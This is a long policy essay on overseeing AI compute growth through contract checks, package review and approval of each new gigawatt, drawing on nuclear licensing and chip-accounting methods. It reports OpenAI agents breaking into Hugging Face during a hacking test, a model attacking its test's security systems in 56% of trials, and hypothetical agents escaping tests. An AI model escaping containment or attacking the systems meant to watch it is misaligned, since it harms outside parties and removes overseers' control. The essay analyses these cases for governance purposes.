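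A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection may generate its own power, and may then need a permit from a different official. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines to run its Colossus data centre. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines operating without permits, while the company relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 of them. The department had to decide whether the turbines met air-pollution rules, and had no authority to ask what xAI was training with the electricity.

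A utility that added a question about AI safety to its approvals would run into a basic rule of American energy law, which forbids undue discrimination between similar customers. If two sites place the same load on the network, the utility can't refuse one of them because it distrusts the tenant's models. A county planner has more discretion but usually has no staff who could evaluate a frontier model, and a developer could take its project to another county. A state or national legislature could make a grid connection depend on a separate safety approval, but another body would have to carry out the safety review.

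Newer chips can also weaken a limit set in megawatts. If the owner of a site approved for 400 megawatts installs chips that do twice as much computing per watt, the site's computing capacity doubles without a new grid connection and probably without a new building permit. The utility has no reason to object because the load on its lines hasn't changed.

### When OpenAI held back its own training

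Developers themselves control the approval step closest to the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, so a capable model may discover methods its developer did not want.

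OpenAI used the two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and network controls around the training. In August, it announced that its largest planned run of this kind would stay on hold longer while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A second concern was the new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for judging its models that it first published in 2023. A model's capabilities count as critical if, for instance, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*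 (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had first put new safety and security requirements in place, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also confirms that Astra had reached the critical level.

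Some of the evidence was about how models behave, which no investor or utility examines. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, so they measured what the models would attempt, not whether the attempts would succeed in normal use.

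These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. The results also concern Astra, while the run on hold was meant for later versions of it. OpenAI's stated condition for that run was a safer and more secure training environment. That condition is sensible because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but it means OpenAI had to judge the future model partly from its predecessor.

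### Who could have stopped the restart?

OpenAI did not name any outside body whose consent it needed to restart the run, or say that officials had approved the restart. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plans to delay Astra.

In 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the Safety and Security Committee of its controlling nonprofit could halt the release of a model, even one that passed the company's own thresholds. This check sits above the company's managers, so it is stronger than a policy they can rewrite on their own. However, the committee is still part of the same organisation, and the published promise covers releasing models, not buying more compute.

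Supporters of developers' own gates can point out that OpenAI acted within weeks, on evidence no outsider had, and accepted what it called "great cost". A new agency would probably have been slower. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste about $101 million. OpenAI could reduce that loss by moving machines to other work, since it kept its smaller training runs and customer products going.

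The same cost is a reason not to rely on this gate alone. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer owes rent even during a pause, so the pressure to restart grows with how much capacity it has reserved. It also has to worry that a competitor will keep training. OpenAI may have resisted both pressures in August, but the next developer might not, and its customers and neighbours would have no way to make it stay paused.

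In September 2026 OpenAI itself argued for a firmer requirement, that developers make a safety case before frontier training runs continue. Others could then examine why the developer expects the model to stay contained and what the developer would do if that expectation were wrong. However, the statement is not binding, and it covers only training runs, so a developer whose safety case failed could keep all its chips and continue ordering more.

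### From one training run to the next gigawatt

A hold on training controls how a developer uses compute it has already obtained. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a Stargate site, in its largest training run so far. If those chips used as much power as the ones in Abilene, the run needed a little over 200 megawatts. Another gigawatt could then power nearly five such runs at once.

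A reasonable argument is that overseers should leave capacity alone and control only its use. Most of a new data centre may end up serving ordinary customers, and refusing the whole gigawatt would disrupt that service, while a hold on one risky run would not. Capacity also takes years to build, so the evidence available when a developer signs a lease may be out of date when the machines start.

That argument depends on someone being able to stop the risky run later, and at present mainly the developer can. It also depends on capacity being harmless until a developer starts a particular run. With another gigawatt, a developer can train a larger model, run more copies of an existing one, and do both before outsiders understand what the last model can do. A developer that has bought more capacity also loses more by waiting.

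In the 5 GW example, the developer's agents might escape from a test during the second step and attack another company. Under a warrant like AMD's, the supplier would still owe the developer shares once the developer had bought enough chips and met the other conditions. The utility would still connect the third gigawatt when the lines were ready. The developer might pause its largest run for a few weeks, improve its safeguards and continue. All three could do their jobs properly without anyone deciding whether the developer should get a third gigawatt after the attack.

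In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and also signed the lease for several gigawatts of computing capacity in Ohio. The two decisions may have been compatible, since the first machines there are not due until 2028 and OpenAI could have much better safeguards by then. But no public rule required OpenAI to show that it would have them, or assigned anyone to check before the capacity arrived.

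## How must approval of the next increment be designed if it is to bind?

An approval binds only if the developer cannot lawfully use the next block of capacity without it and the official can realistically refuse it. The second condition is harder to meet because, by the time the official sees the evidence, the developer may have signed for the capacity and the landlord may have finished the building. The procedure must therefore specify what evidence is enough, when the official decides, and who pays for a refusal.

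### From notification to permission

University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes a gradual route to regulating large training runs in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would first require developers to announce these runs in advance. Later, developers would have to submit a safety case covering the model's expected capabilities, its security and the planned tests, which independent assessors would examine. Eventually, each run would need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments already do, and could go ahead only if the developer satisfied the regulator that the risk was low enough.

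Belfield expects the burden to be small, because only a few companies can carry out such runs, each perhaps once or twice a year, and they already plan them carefully. That is plausible for the paperwork, but a refusal could burden a developer far more.

His proposal applies to training runs, while increment approval applies to capacity. The two can complement each other, because a regulator who approves only capacity has little control over how the developer uses it. Belfield partly links them by making access to large numbers of chips depend on following the training rules.

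### A procedure for the third gigawatt

In the invented 5 GW example, the developer has 2 GW running and wants a third gigawatt. The table gives one workable set of rules, with illustrative amounts and time limits.

| Part of the procedure | Rule for the third gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Increment | Another 1 GW of site power or another 18 billion TPP, whichever comes first, across all the developer's sites and affiliates |
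| Evidence | A safety case for the models the developer expects to train and run, a record of incidents in the first two steps, and an outside test of security |
| Decider | A public agency with legal power to forbid the use of unapproved capacity |
| Timing | The main decision before payment for the chips becomes binding, then a short check before power-on |
| Deadline | 90 days from a complete application, with one possible extension of 60 days |
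| Silence | The capacity stays off, and the developer can ask a court to order a decision |
| Conditions | Approval for part of the gigawatt, or for serving customers but not for training larger models |
| Appeal | Fast court review, during which the agency's decision stands |
| Running total | A review of all 3 GW together |

The agency should publish the evidence it requires before anyone applies, so that a rejected developer can see where it fell short. The requirements can rise with each step. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 he judged that no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal hackers and disloyal employees. An agency might require level three for the third gigawatt. For the fifth, it might require level four, which is meant to resist most attacks by states.

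If the developer's agents had escaped from a test during the second step, the agency would want to know how they got out and whether outside testers could still reproduce the escape. It could then approve 400 MW for existing customers and hold back the rest until the developer had fixed the problem. Conditions like this make it easier for an agency to act on a concern that does not justify refusing approval entirely.

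### What is the right to refuse worth?

Suppose the third gigawatt has an 80% chance of bringing society a net gain of $20 billion and a 20% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. An agency could respond in several ways.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without testing | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 | −$4 billion |
| Always refuse | No gain and no harm | 0 |
| Use a perfect test | 0.8 × 20 | +$16 billion |
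| Use a test that catches half the bad cases | 0.8 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | +$6 billion |
| Use the same test when it also rejects a tenth of the good cases | 0.72 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | +$4.4 billion |

Even a poor test is worth having here, as long as the agency refuses approval when the test finds danger. If it approves every application regardless of the result, it again loses $4 billion on average.

The result depends heavily on how likely the harm is and how large it would be. If the chance were 5%, approving without a test would be worth $14 billion, and the test with both kinds of error would raise that to only $14.6 billion. But if the possible harm were $1,000 billion, approving without a test would lose $31 billion on average, even at 5%. No one has reliable figures for the probability or the size of the harm, and much of the disagreement about increment approval comes from different guesses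 about them.

Delay also has a cost. Scaled up, the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies that holding back 1 GW for a year costs about $5.4 billion. In the original example, a year's wait would reduce the value of the imperfect test from $4.4 billion to about $0.5 billion. If the chance of harm were 5%, even a six-month wait would make the test worse than approving without a test.

The agency can avoid most of this cost by reviewing the application while builders and utilities do their own work. OpenAI entered its Ohio lease about two years before the first machines were due. According to the think tank IFP, a new American transmission line takes ten years to build on average. A 90-day review during such a period might cause no delay if the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

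With the same gains and losses, approving an increment without information is worse than refusing it whenever the chance of harm is above one in six. This suggests that above that level, the increment should count as refused if the agency misses its deadline. For a low-risk increment, such as capacity that will only run a well-tested model, a missed deadline could reasonably count as approval. Merger law often works that way, since the parties may complete their deal if the waiting period ends without a challenge.

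### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a mathematical case for this kind of control. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may prove good or bad. The firm learns both by scaling up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which postpones any benefits. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it gets an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all the harm.

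The regulator sets a limit for each period:

scale in period t ≤ limit in period t

The firm may not exceed the limit, and it pays no tax or penalty below it. The regulator sets each limit at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and adjusts later limits as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in the model gives the public a better worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns and however willing it is to take risks.

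The limit works because a firm that is more willing to take risks than the public is will hold back only when caution is also good for the public. The regulator therefore benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to extract it. The proof also shows that, when the technology has only a finite number of possible scales, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

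For the 5 GW example, the theory supports deciding on the third gigawatt after seeing what happened with the second, rather than approving a five-step timetable at signing, because limits fixed at signing could not reflect new evidence. However, the model has only one firm and a regulator who cares only about the public. It leaves out lobbyists and contracts that make refusal expensive.

### Take-or-pay and the pressure to approve

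If the developer is already bound by the take-or-pay duty when the agency refuses the third gigawatt, it must still pay $40 billion of the step's $50 billion price and gets nothing in return. For society, this is mainly a transfer, since the developer's loss is income for the landlord and the supplier. The agency should therefore leave the payment out of its estimate of costs and benefits, but count any real waste, such as idle chips.

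The agency may find it hard to ignore the $40 billion payment if it expects to be blamed for a bankruptcy. If it ignores the payment, it should refuse approval when the chance of harm is above one in six. If it counts the payment as a social loss, it will refuse only when the chance is above one in two, so it could approve a step with a 40% chance of causing $100 billion of harm.

The payment also affects what the developer is willing to reveal. Suppose the developer would receive half the gain from a good step and bear a tenth of the harm from a bad one. If it privately learned that the third step was certain to go badly, going ahead would cost it $10 billion, but a refusal would cost it $40 billion. It would then have a strong reason to hide what it knew from an agency that relied on it for much of its evidence.

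A law could fix this by delaying the duty to pay for each increment until the agency approves it. The contract could still include a modest cancellation fee to cover the supplier's preparations. With a fee of $2 billion, a developer that knew the step was dangerous would do better to withdraw. An agency that wrongly counted the fee as a social loss would move its threshold only from 16.7% to 18.3%.

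Suppliers and lenders would then carry more of the risk that approval is refused. They would probably charge for it, and some projects would not find funding. But they would have a reason to ask about the developer's safety record before they built anything. The change would be easiest in new contracts, since a customer with existing terms like OpenAI's with CoreWeave would probably still owe the fees.

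### Deciding before the money is spent

American nuclear regulators faced a similar timing problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the original two-step process, in which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. For the construction permit, the company submits a safety report, an independent committee of experts gives advice, and a board holds a public hearing. The company submits its final safety report only when it applies for the operating licence.

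In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), labour unions challenged a permit for an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to operate it, and the Court upheld it. Justice William O. Douglas warned in his dissent that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the company over the public. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. The reactor later received its operating licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. This doesn't prove that the money already spent influenced the licence, but the pressure Douglas described would be much greater with $50 billion at stake.

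The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how expensive a late refusal can be. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, at first expected it to cost at most $75 million and began construction in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal rules required plant owners to plan evacuations with state and local governments. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not safely evacuate residents, and the governor ordered state officials not to approve the company's plan. The company finished the plant in 1984 and got federal permission for tests at 5% of full power, but in 1989 it agreed never to operate the plant commercially, and the state's power authority bought it for one dollar. The total cost had reached about $6 billion, and Long Island residents paid most of it.

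Shoreham is partly a counterexample to Douglas, because opponents did stop a completed plant. But they stopped it through the county and the state, which had not issued the construction permit. A developer could face the same problem if one agency approved its data centre and another could later veto the models that would run there.

According to the nuclear trade association NEI, fear of losing a large investment at the operating stage led to the combined licence, which the NRC introduced in 1989. A combined licence lists in advance the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass. The company can load fuel only after the NRC confirms that the plant has passed them. The NRC must announce the planned operation at least 180 days before fuel loading. Opponents can then get a hearing only by showing that the plant has not met or will not meet the licence's criteria.

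An AI agency could copy this approach for security, power meters and emergency shutdown, because it can set those requirements before construction. The approach would be much less suitable for judging models. A reactor's design changes little between the licence and start-up, but a developer may release several generations of models in that time, so criteria written in 2026 could miss a danger that testers first discover in 2028.

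The main decision on each increment should therefore come as late as possible without stranding most of the investment. In the 5 GW example, if the agency decides before the $35 billion chip payment becomes binding, a refusal strands at most the other $15 billion. Another tenant may also be able to use the building. The developer could start work on the site earlier at its own risk. The NRC allows something similar through a limited work authorisation, under which a company must restore the site if it does not get its permit.

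Chips may have to be ordered a year ahead, so some evidence will be old by the time the machines start. At the final check, the agency should be able to reopen its decision for a few stated reasons, such as a serious escape or a model that passes a published danger threshold. A short list would protect the public from a major new risk without exposing lenders to every change of opinion.

### What should the agency count?

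Suppose that, when it applies for its third gigawatt, the developer in the example has the following capacity:

| Stage | Amount | How to check it | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | 5 GW, or 2.5 million chips | Signed contracts, options and guarantees | Capacity that nobody ever builds |
| Delivered | 1.3 million chips | Suppliers' shipping records, serial numbers and a count at the site | Chips in storage or moved elsewhere |
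| Powered | 2 GW, or 1 million chips | Utility meters, records from on-site generators and inspections | The type of chip and its use |
| Used | An average of 700,000 chips | Job records, bills and network data | What the developer was computing |

An inspector who checked only the electricity meters would miss 300,000 chips in storage, which could draw another 600 MW once the developer plugged them in. The agency needs contracts for early warning, chip orders to know when to decide, power readings to detect unapproved operation, and usage records to help enforce conditions.

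To convert gigawatts into chips, the table assumes that each chip needs 2 kilowatts of site power. IFP gives 1,000 watts as the peak demand of Nvidia's B200 chip, and the assumption doubles this to cover servers, networking and cooling. That is roughly the ratio at OpenAI's site in Abilene. At Nvidia's rating of about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a B200 has a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. One gigawatt therefore gives:

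1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 500,000 chips

500,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = 18 billion TPP

That is 1,500 times the limit in the export rule on remote access. If an older H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts of site power, one gigawatt supports about 714,000 of them, with a combined 11.3 billion TPP. Replacing them with B200s would raise total TPP by about 60% without using more electricity, so the procedure limits both power and TPP.

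Neither figure shows how much work the chips have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit in which cloud providers calculate this for each customer:

compute used = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 B200s, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, would do 10²⁶ operations of training in about 2.6 days. President Biden's executive order required developers to report a training run at that level. The threshold identifies frontier developers, but a single gigawatt can pass it in under three days, so it doesn't help an agency decide between a third gigawatt and a fourth.

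Some proposed treaties would set far tighter limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. At the 16-bit rating, one gigawatt of B200s runs at about 11 times the looser limit. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, including a single server with eight B200s. Increment approval can use a much larger unit because it is meant only for frontier developers. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls.

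*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technical checks best suited to an international treaty mostly need more research or remain speculative. A national agency with a right of entry can do a lot without them by counting racks and comparing serial numbers with suppliers' records. Checking a condition such as "no training of larger models" is harder, because usage records can suggest training, but a developer might disguise it or split the work between cloud providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information about their customers.

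Belfield mentions a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor does not see the developer's data.

Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a special rate category for blockchain computing. If it discovers within five years of connecting a customer that their actual use differs from the one they declared, it can impose different connection costs.

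### How to stop a developer from splitting a project

If approval applies only to new sites of 1 GW or more, a developer can avoid it by ordering five sites of 200 MW through five companies. Environmental law has dealt with the same tactic for decades. US courts call it segmentation when an agency reviews connected projects separately and so avoids considering their combined effects. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the energy regulator had done this with four upgrades to a single gas pipeline. The upgrades were physically connected, depended on one another financially and overlapped in time.

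The European Court of Justice similarly held in a 1999 case against Ireland that a country could not set size thresholds that let developers avoid environmental assessment by splitting up projects whose combined effects were significant.

However, an agency should not rely on judges to treat separate projects as one. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about how far an environmental review must extend, and held that a review of a Utah railway did not have to cover oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The statute for increment approval should therefore specify which capacity must be counted together.

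The simplest rule would be to keep a running total of each developer's capacity. Suppose a developer has approval for 2 GW and adds three sites of 300 MW each. It has used 900 MW of its next gigawatt, so a fourth site of only 200 MW would take it past that gigawatt and require approval. The total should include rented capacity, affiliates and special purpose vehicles, because ownership is easy to rearrange. The export rule already combines linked data centres, and a developer-wide total would also count unlinked ones.

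This matters more as training across separate sites improves. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that recent methods have made training large models on scattered hardware more feasible. A rule that covers only giant buildings will gradually become easier to evade.

### Which powers exist already?

In the United States, BIS can refuse an export licence for chips, but it has no such power over sales to domestic data centres. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a voluntary federal framework for evaluating advanced models before release. In July 2026 it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover or whether the framework was truly voluntary. In any case, the framework concerns model releases, and a developer can add computing capacity without releasing a model.

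State utility regulators have become important in deciding where companies build data centres, according to PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026). But they have no general mandate to judge AI safety. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* describes a bill that passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and still needs the House's approval. The bill would require the federal energy regulator to set financial protections for data centres above 20 MW, and would restrict the cancellation of some existing permits. An AI agency, by contrast, needs to be able to withdraw an approval if serious new evidence appears.

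The federal government has more freedom on its own land. In future leases of sites like the one in Ohio, the Energy Department could make each increment depend on a safety decision. IFP proposes a related bargain, in which the government would create zones, partly on federal land, for clusters of at least 5 GW. Companies would commit to strong security in return for faster permits and help with financing. A developer that disliked the terms could still build on private land.

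For private sites, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritise contracts and allocate materials for national defence. But the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and blocking a $50 billion domestic project on safety grounds would probably count as one.

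The European Union has stronger powers over models. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The developer must then assess and reduce any serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But it cannot stop a developer from adding another gigawatt of computing capacity. Data centres above 500 kilowatts already report their energy performance each year, and these reports could provide a basis for a register, but the EU too would need new legislation to require approval of increments.

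Such a law would have a precedent in Singapore, where the government rations new data-centre capacity through a competition. One round had at least 200 MW on offer, with more possible for projects with innovative green energy. The selection test concerns energy, but the government decides in advance how much each winner may build.

A new law could also enforce approval through the electricity supply. Many American utilities already wait for a building or electrical inspector's approval before they connect permanent service. They could wait for the AI agency's approval in the same way, without having to judge safety themselves. Because developers can install their own generators, the law should also directly prohibit them from operating unapproved computing capacity.

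### Keeping the decider independent

An agency that repeatedly approves a few companies' projects may come to depend on them. It will want to hire their engineers, and its own staff may hope to work for them later. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress separated these jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation. The same concern applies to the Commerce Department, which licenses AI chips and also promotes American AI exports.

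It also applies to the part of Belfield's plan that proposes an international agency to both spread the benefits of frontier AI and monitor its safety, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The promise of these benefits may persuade more countries to join, but the officials who decide on increments should not also have to meet targets for AI growth.

A levy on all large data centres could fund the agency, so that its income did not depend on granting approvals. An independent panel could publish its advice before each decision, as the nuclear safety committee does. The agency could also publish its reasons, with security details removed, so that outsiders could see whether it treated developers alike.

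Developers need a right of appeal in case an overcautious or hostile agency blocks a safe project. People who think an approval was too lenient should also be able to appeal, or the agency will face legal pressure from only one side. Judges are poorly equipped to redo a model evaluation, but they can check whether the agency followed its published criteria and considered the evidence. If the agency has refused an increment, that capacity should stay off until the court rules, because a model trained during the appeal could spread in ways a later ruling couldn't reverse.

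### What if developers or their rivals go abroad?

Strict rules in one country may encourage developers to build in another. IFP reports that American companies were already looking to the Middle East for power, and Gulf states can also offer a lot of capital. A law that covered only domestic sites could move the third gigawatt from Ohio to Abu Dhabi without reducing the danger.

A running total that included foreign capacity would remove much of that incentive for American developers. The United States could enforce it through its authority over these developers and, for now, through its control of chip exports. OpenAI and several other American companies can already receive chips in the UAE without a new licence for each shipment, so the government would have to close that gap first. Faster permits for developers that accept the rules, as IFP suggests, would also make staying more attractive.

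These approval rules would not stop a foreign competitor, so a delay could reduce safety if a less careful Chinese company catches up while an American developer waits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that learns partly from the leader's advances. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests. This weakens the objection to a short delay, but the lead still runs out eventually.

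Gan also studies an agreement in which both countries pause. If their computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the old frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation in the model can last only 18.9 months. An agreement that also limited new capacity should last longer, which is a reason to control increments as well as training runs. The exact figure depends on the example's assumptions and shouldn't guide policy.

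Governments may also want to prepare for a limit they do not yet think necessary. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for keeping the ability to restrain AI development in case major governments later decide that the risks are unacceptable. The system it considers would place large groups of chips in monitored data centres and track new chips to ensure they went only to such centres. Even an agency that approved every increment for the next two years could use that time to install meters and build a register of chips, so that it would not have to start by finding them in an emergency.

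### When better algorithms need fewer chips

Better algorithms can let a developer do more with the capacity it already has. Suppose that each year they halve the computing needed for a given result. After one year, the 2 GW already running in the example can do what would once have taken 4 GW, so the developer has in effect gained its third and fourth gigawatts without applying for approval.

Lowering the threshold each year would deal with some of this, but it would cover more companies and require the agency to estimate algorithmic progress that developers keep secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that controls tied to training compute will need continual adjustment, and eventually tests of what models can do. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

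Increment approval should therefore have a second trigger that does not depend on capacity. If a model passes a published danger threshold, the agency would review the developer's existing machines even if the developer had not asked for more. Approvals could also expire after two years, so that the agency regularly reconsidered the developer's total capacity. This would worry lenders whose loans last longer. The agency could reassure them by promising in advance that a renewal review could restrict training but, unless it found a serious danger, would not stop the developer from serving customers and earning the money to pay its rent.

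## How do the three levels perform on the same case?

An agency that approves each new gigawatt could still miss a secret discount or a tenant with a Chinese parent company. To compare what each level catches, suppose four things happen to the invented 5 GW deal, each in a separate scenario. Suppose also that all three levels exist, although no country yet has an agency that approves increments.

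### Capacity resold to a barred customer

The developer, an American company, has spare chips at a site in Malaysia. Its take-or-pay terms require it to pay for most of them even if it doesn't use them, so it rents out 10 megawatts of capacity through a reseller, whose real customer is an AI company based in China. At 2 kilowatts of site power per B200, the customer gets 5,000 chips, or 180 million TPP. This is 15 times the limit in the remote-access rule, but the 10 megawatts are only 0.5% of the developer's 2 GW. The government may not have looked closely at the site before delivery, because American-owned users in Malaysia can be exempt from the country licence.

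Contract compliance works best here if the contracts have the right clauses. A supplier entitled to regular updates could learn about the reseller within months, and the site's operator could cut off the service the same day. BIS can also act before a company's own checks find anything. It can impose a licence requirement by telling a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

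A package reviewer would have finished its review when the deal was signed, before the reseller appeared. The approval agency might find the tenant in the usage records when the developer applied for its third gigawatt, but it could easily overlook a tenant using 0.5% of the capacity. None of the three levels of oversight could undo any training the customer had already done.

### A discount in return for exclusivity

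In the second event, the supplier pays $10 billion at each step for shares worth $6 billion, and the developer promises in a side letter not to buy chips from the supplier's rivals. Someone checking the contracts one by one would find that the developer had paid for its hardware in full and the supplier had paid for the shares on time. Stricter enforcement would make matters worse, because the supplier could sue to enforce the developer's promise.

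A package reviewer with the side letter could calculate how the hidden $4 billion discount affects rivals. Suppose another chipmaker offers a fifth of the hardware for the third gigawatt, which the supplier would sell for $7 billion. If the developer accepts, it loses the discount and pays the supplier $28 billion for the rest. Buying everything from the supplier would cost $31 billion, so the rival can charge at most $3 billion, 57% less than the supplier. If the rival could supply only a tenth of the hardware, it would have to give its chips away and also pay the developer $500 million to match the exclusive deal.

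An equally efficient rival could still profit from the larger order. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, hardware priced at $7 billion costs about $1.75 billion to make. But a newcomer's costs are probably higher.

A competition authority could strike out the exclusivity terms and let the share purchase stand, while a securities regulator could make the supplier correct its reported revenue. Ideally, both would act when the deal is signed, but small passive stakes may not require a merger filing, so the first warning could be a rival's complaint years later. The approval agency would probably never ask for the side letter, and cheap chips would give it no safety reason to refuse a gigawatt of capacity.

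### An incident after the second gigawatt

In the third event, the developer's agents escape from a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Under a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, the cloud provider would be told within 72 hours if the attack affected the provider's own systems, but it could not end the contract because of the attack. The package reviewer would have no reason to review the package again.

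The approval agency could hold back the third gigawatt, but only if it learned of the problem in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's account of the OpenAI case, in which engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. An agency deciding in June would have seen a clean record, so it needs the power to reopen a recent approval.

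Refusing more capacity would also leave the existing models running. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes "state hazard", which builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use, from "step hazard", which comes from advancing to a stronger model. A pause in development stops only the step hazard. The agency would therefore need authority over the first 2 GW too, for example to keep agents off outside networks until the developer had fixed its test environment.

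### A build-up that breaks no rule

In the last event, everyone pays on time, the accounts are accurate, the customers obey the law and no model has caused serious harm. But after the third gigawatt, the agency's expert panel concludes that 5 GW would let the developer build systems that nobody knows how to control.

A compliance check would find nothing wrong. The package reviewer would see the plan for 5 GW first and could warn about the losses if demand failed. It could not block the deal on the grounds that the models were dangerous, and only the approval agency could refuse the fourth gigawatt.

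In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) gives a reason to judge the total. He argues that risk also arises when finance and infrastructure grow faster than the institutions governing them, because early choices become hard to reverse. This could happen even if every AI system passed its own safety checks. He has not tested this conceptual framework against data, so an agency can't use it to determine whether 5 GW is too much.

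The agency could try to reduce the danger by approving the fourth gigawatt only for serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) shows why that might fail, quoting Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The developer could move its customers onto the new machines and train a larger model on the machines this frees up. To prevent this, a limit on training would have to cover all 4 GW.

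A mistake in either direction could cause very large losses. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Doing safety research first reduces this to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity that lets the policy meet its limits on risk and delay, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The main inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off rather than measure it.

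Koh and Sanguanmoo give an example of a possible wrong refusal. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because later systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a lot by building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is a reason for more caution now, but it doesn't show that the benefits of a pause in 2023 would have outweighed its drawbacks.

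### The levels compared

In the table, a wrong yes means letting something harmful go ahead, and a wrong no means stopping something harmless.

| | Contract compliance | Package review | Increment approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object judged | Whether the parties keep their promises and the public rules attached to them | The combined effect of linked purchases, investments and guarantees | Whether the developer may use the next block of capacity |
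| Timing | After signing, for as long as the contract lasts | Around signing, and again if the terms change | Before each increment, with power to reopen |
| Information needed | The contract, bills, delivery records and customer checks | All linked contracts, side letters and share valuations | A safety case, incident records, security tests and total capacity |
| Decider | The other party, a lender, a court or a regulator such as BIS | A competition authority, securities regulator or lender | A public agency with powers under a new law |
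| Remedy | Payment, suspension, termination or a penalty | New terms, corrected accounts or a blocked share purchase | Refusal, partial approval or conditions on use |
| Cost of a wrong yes | A barred customer keeps its chips | Rivals lose orders and investors misjudge the supplier | The developer trains a dangerous model that nobody can recall |
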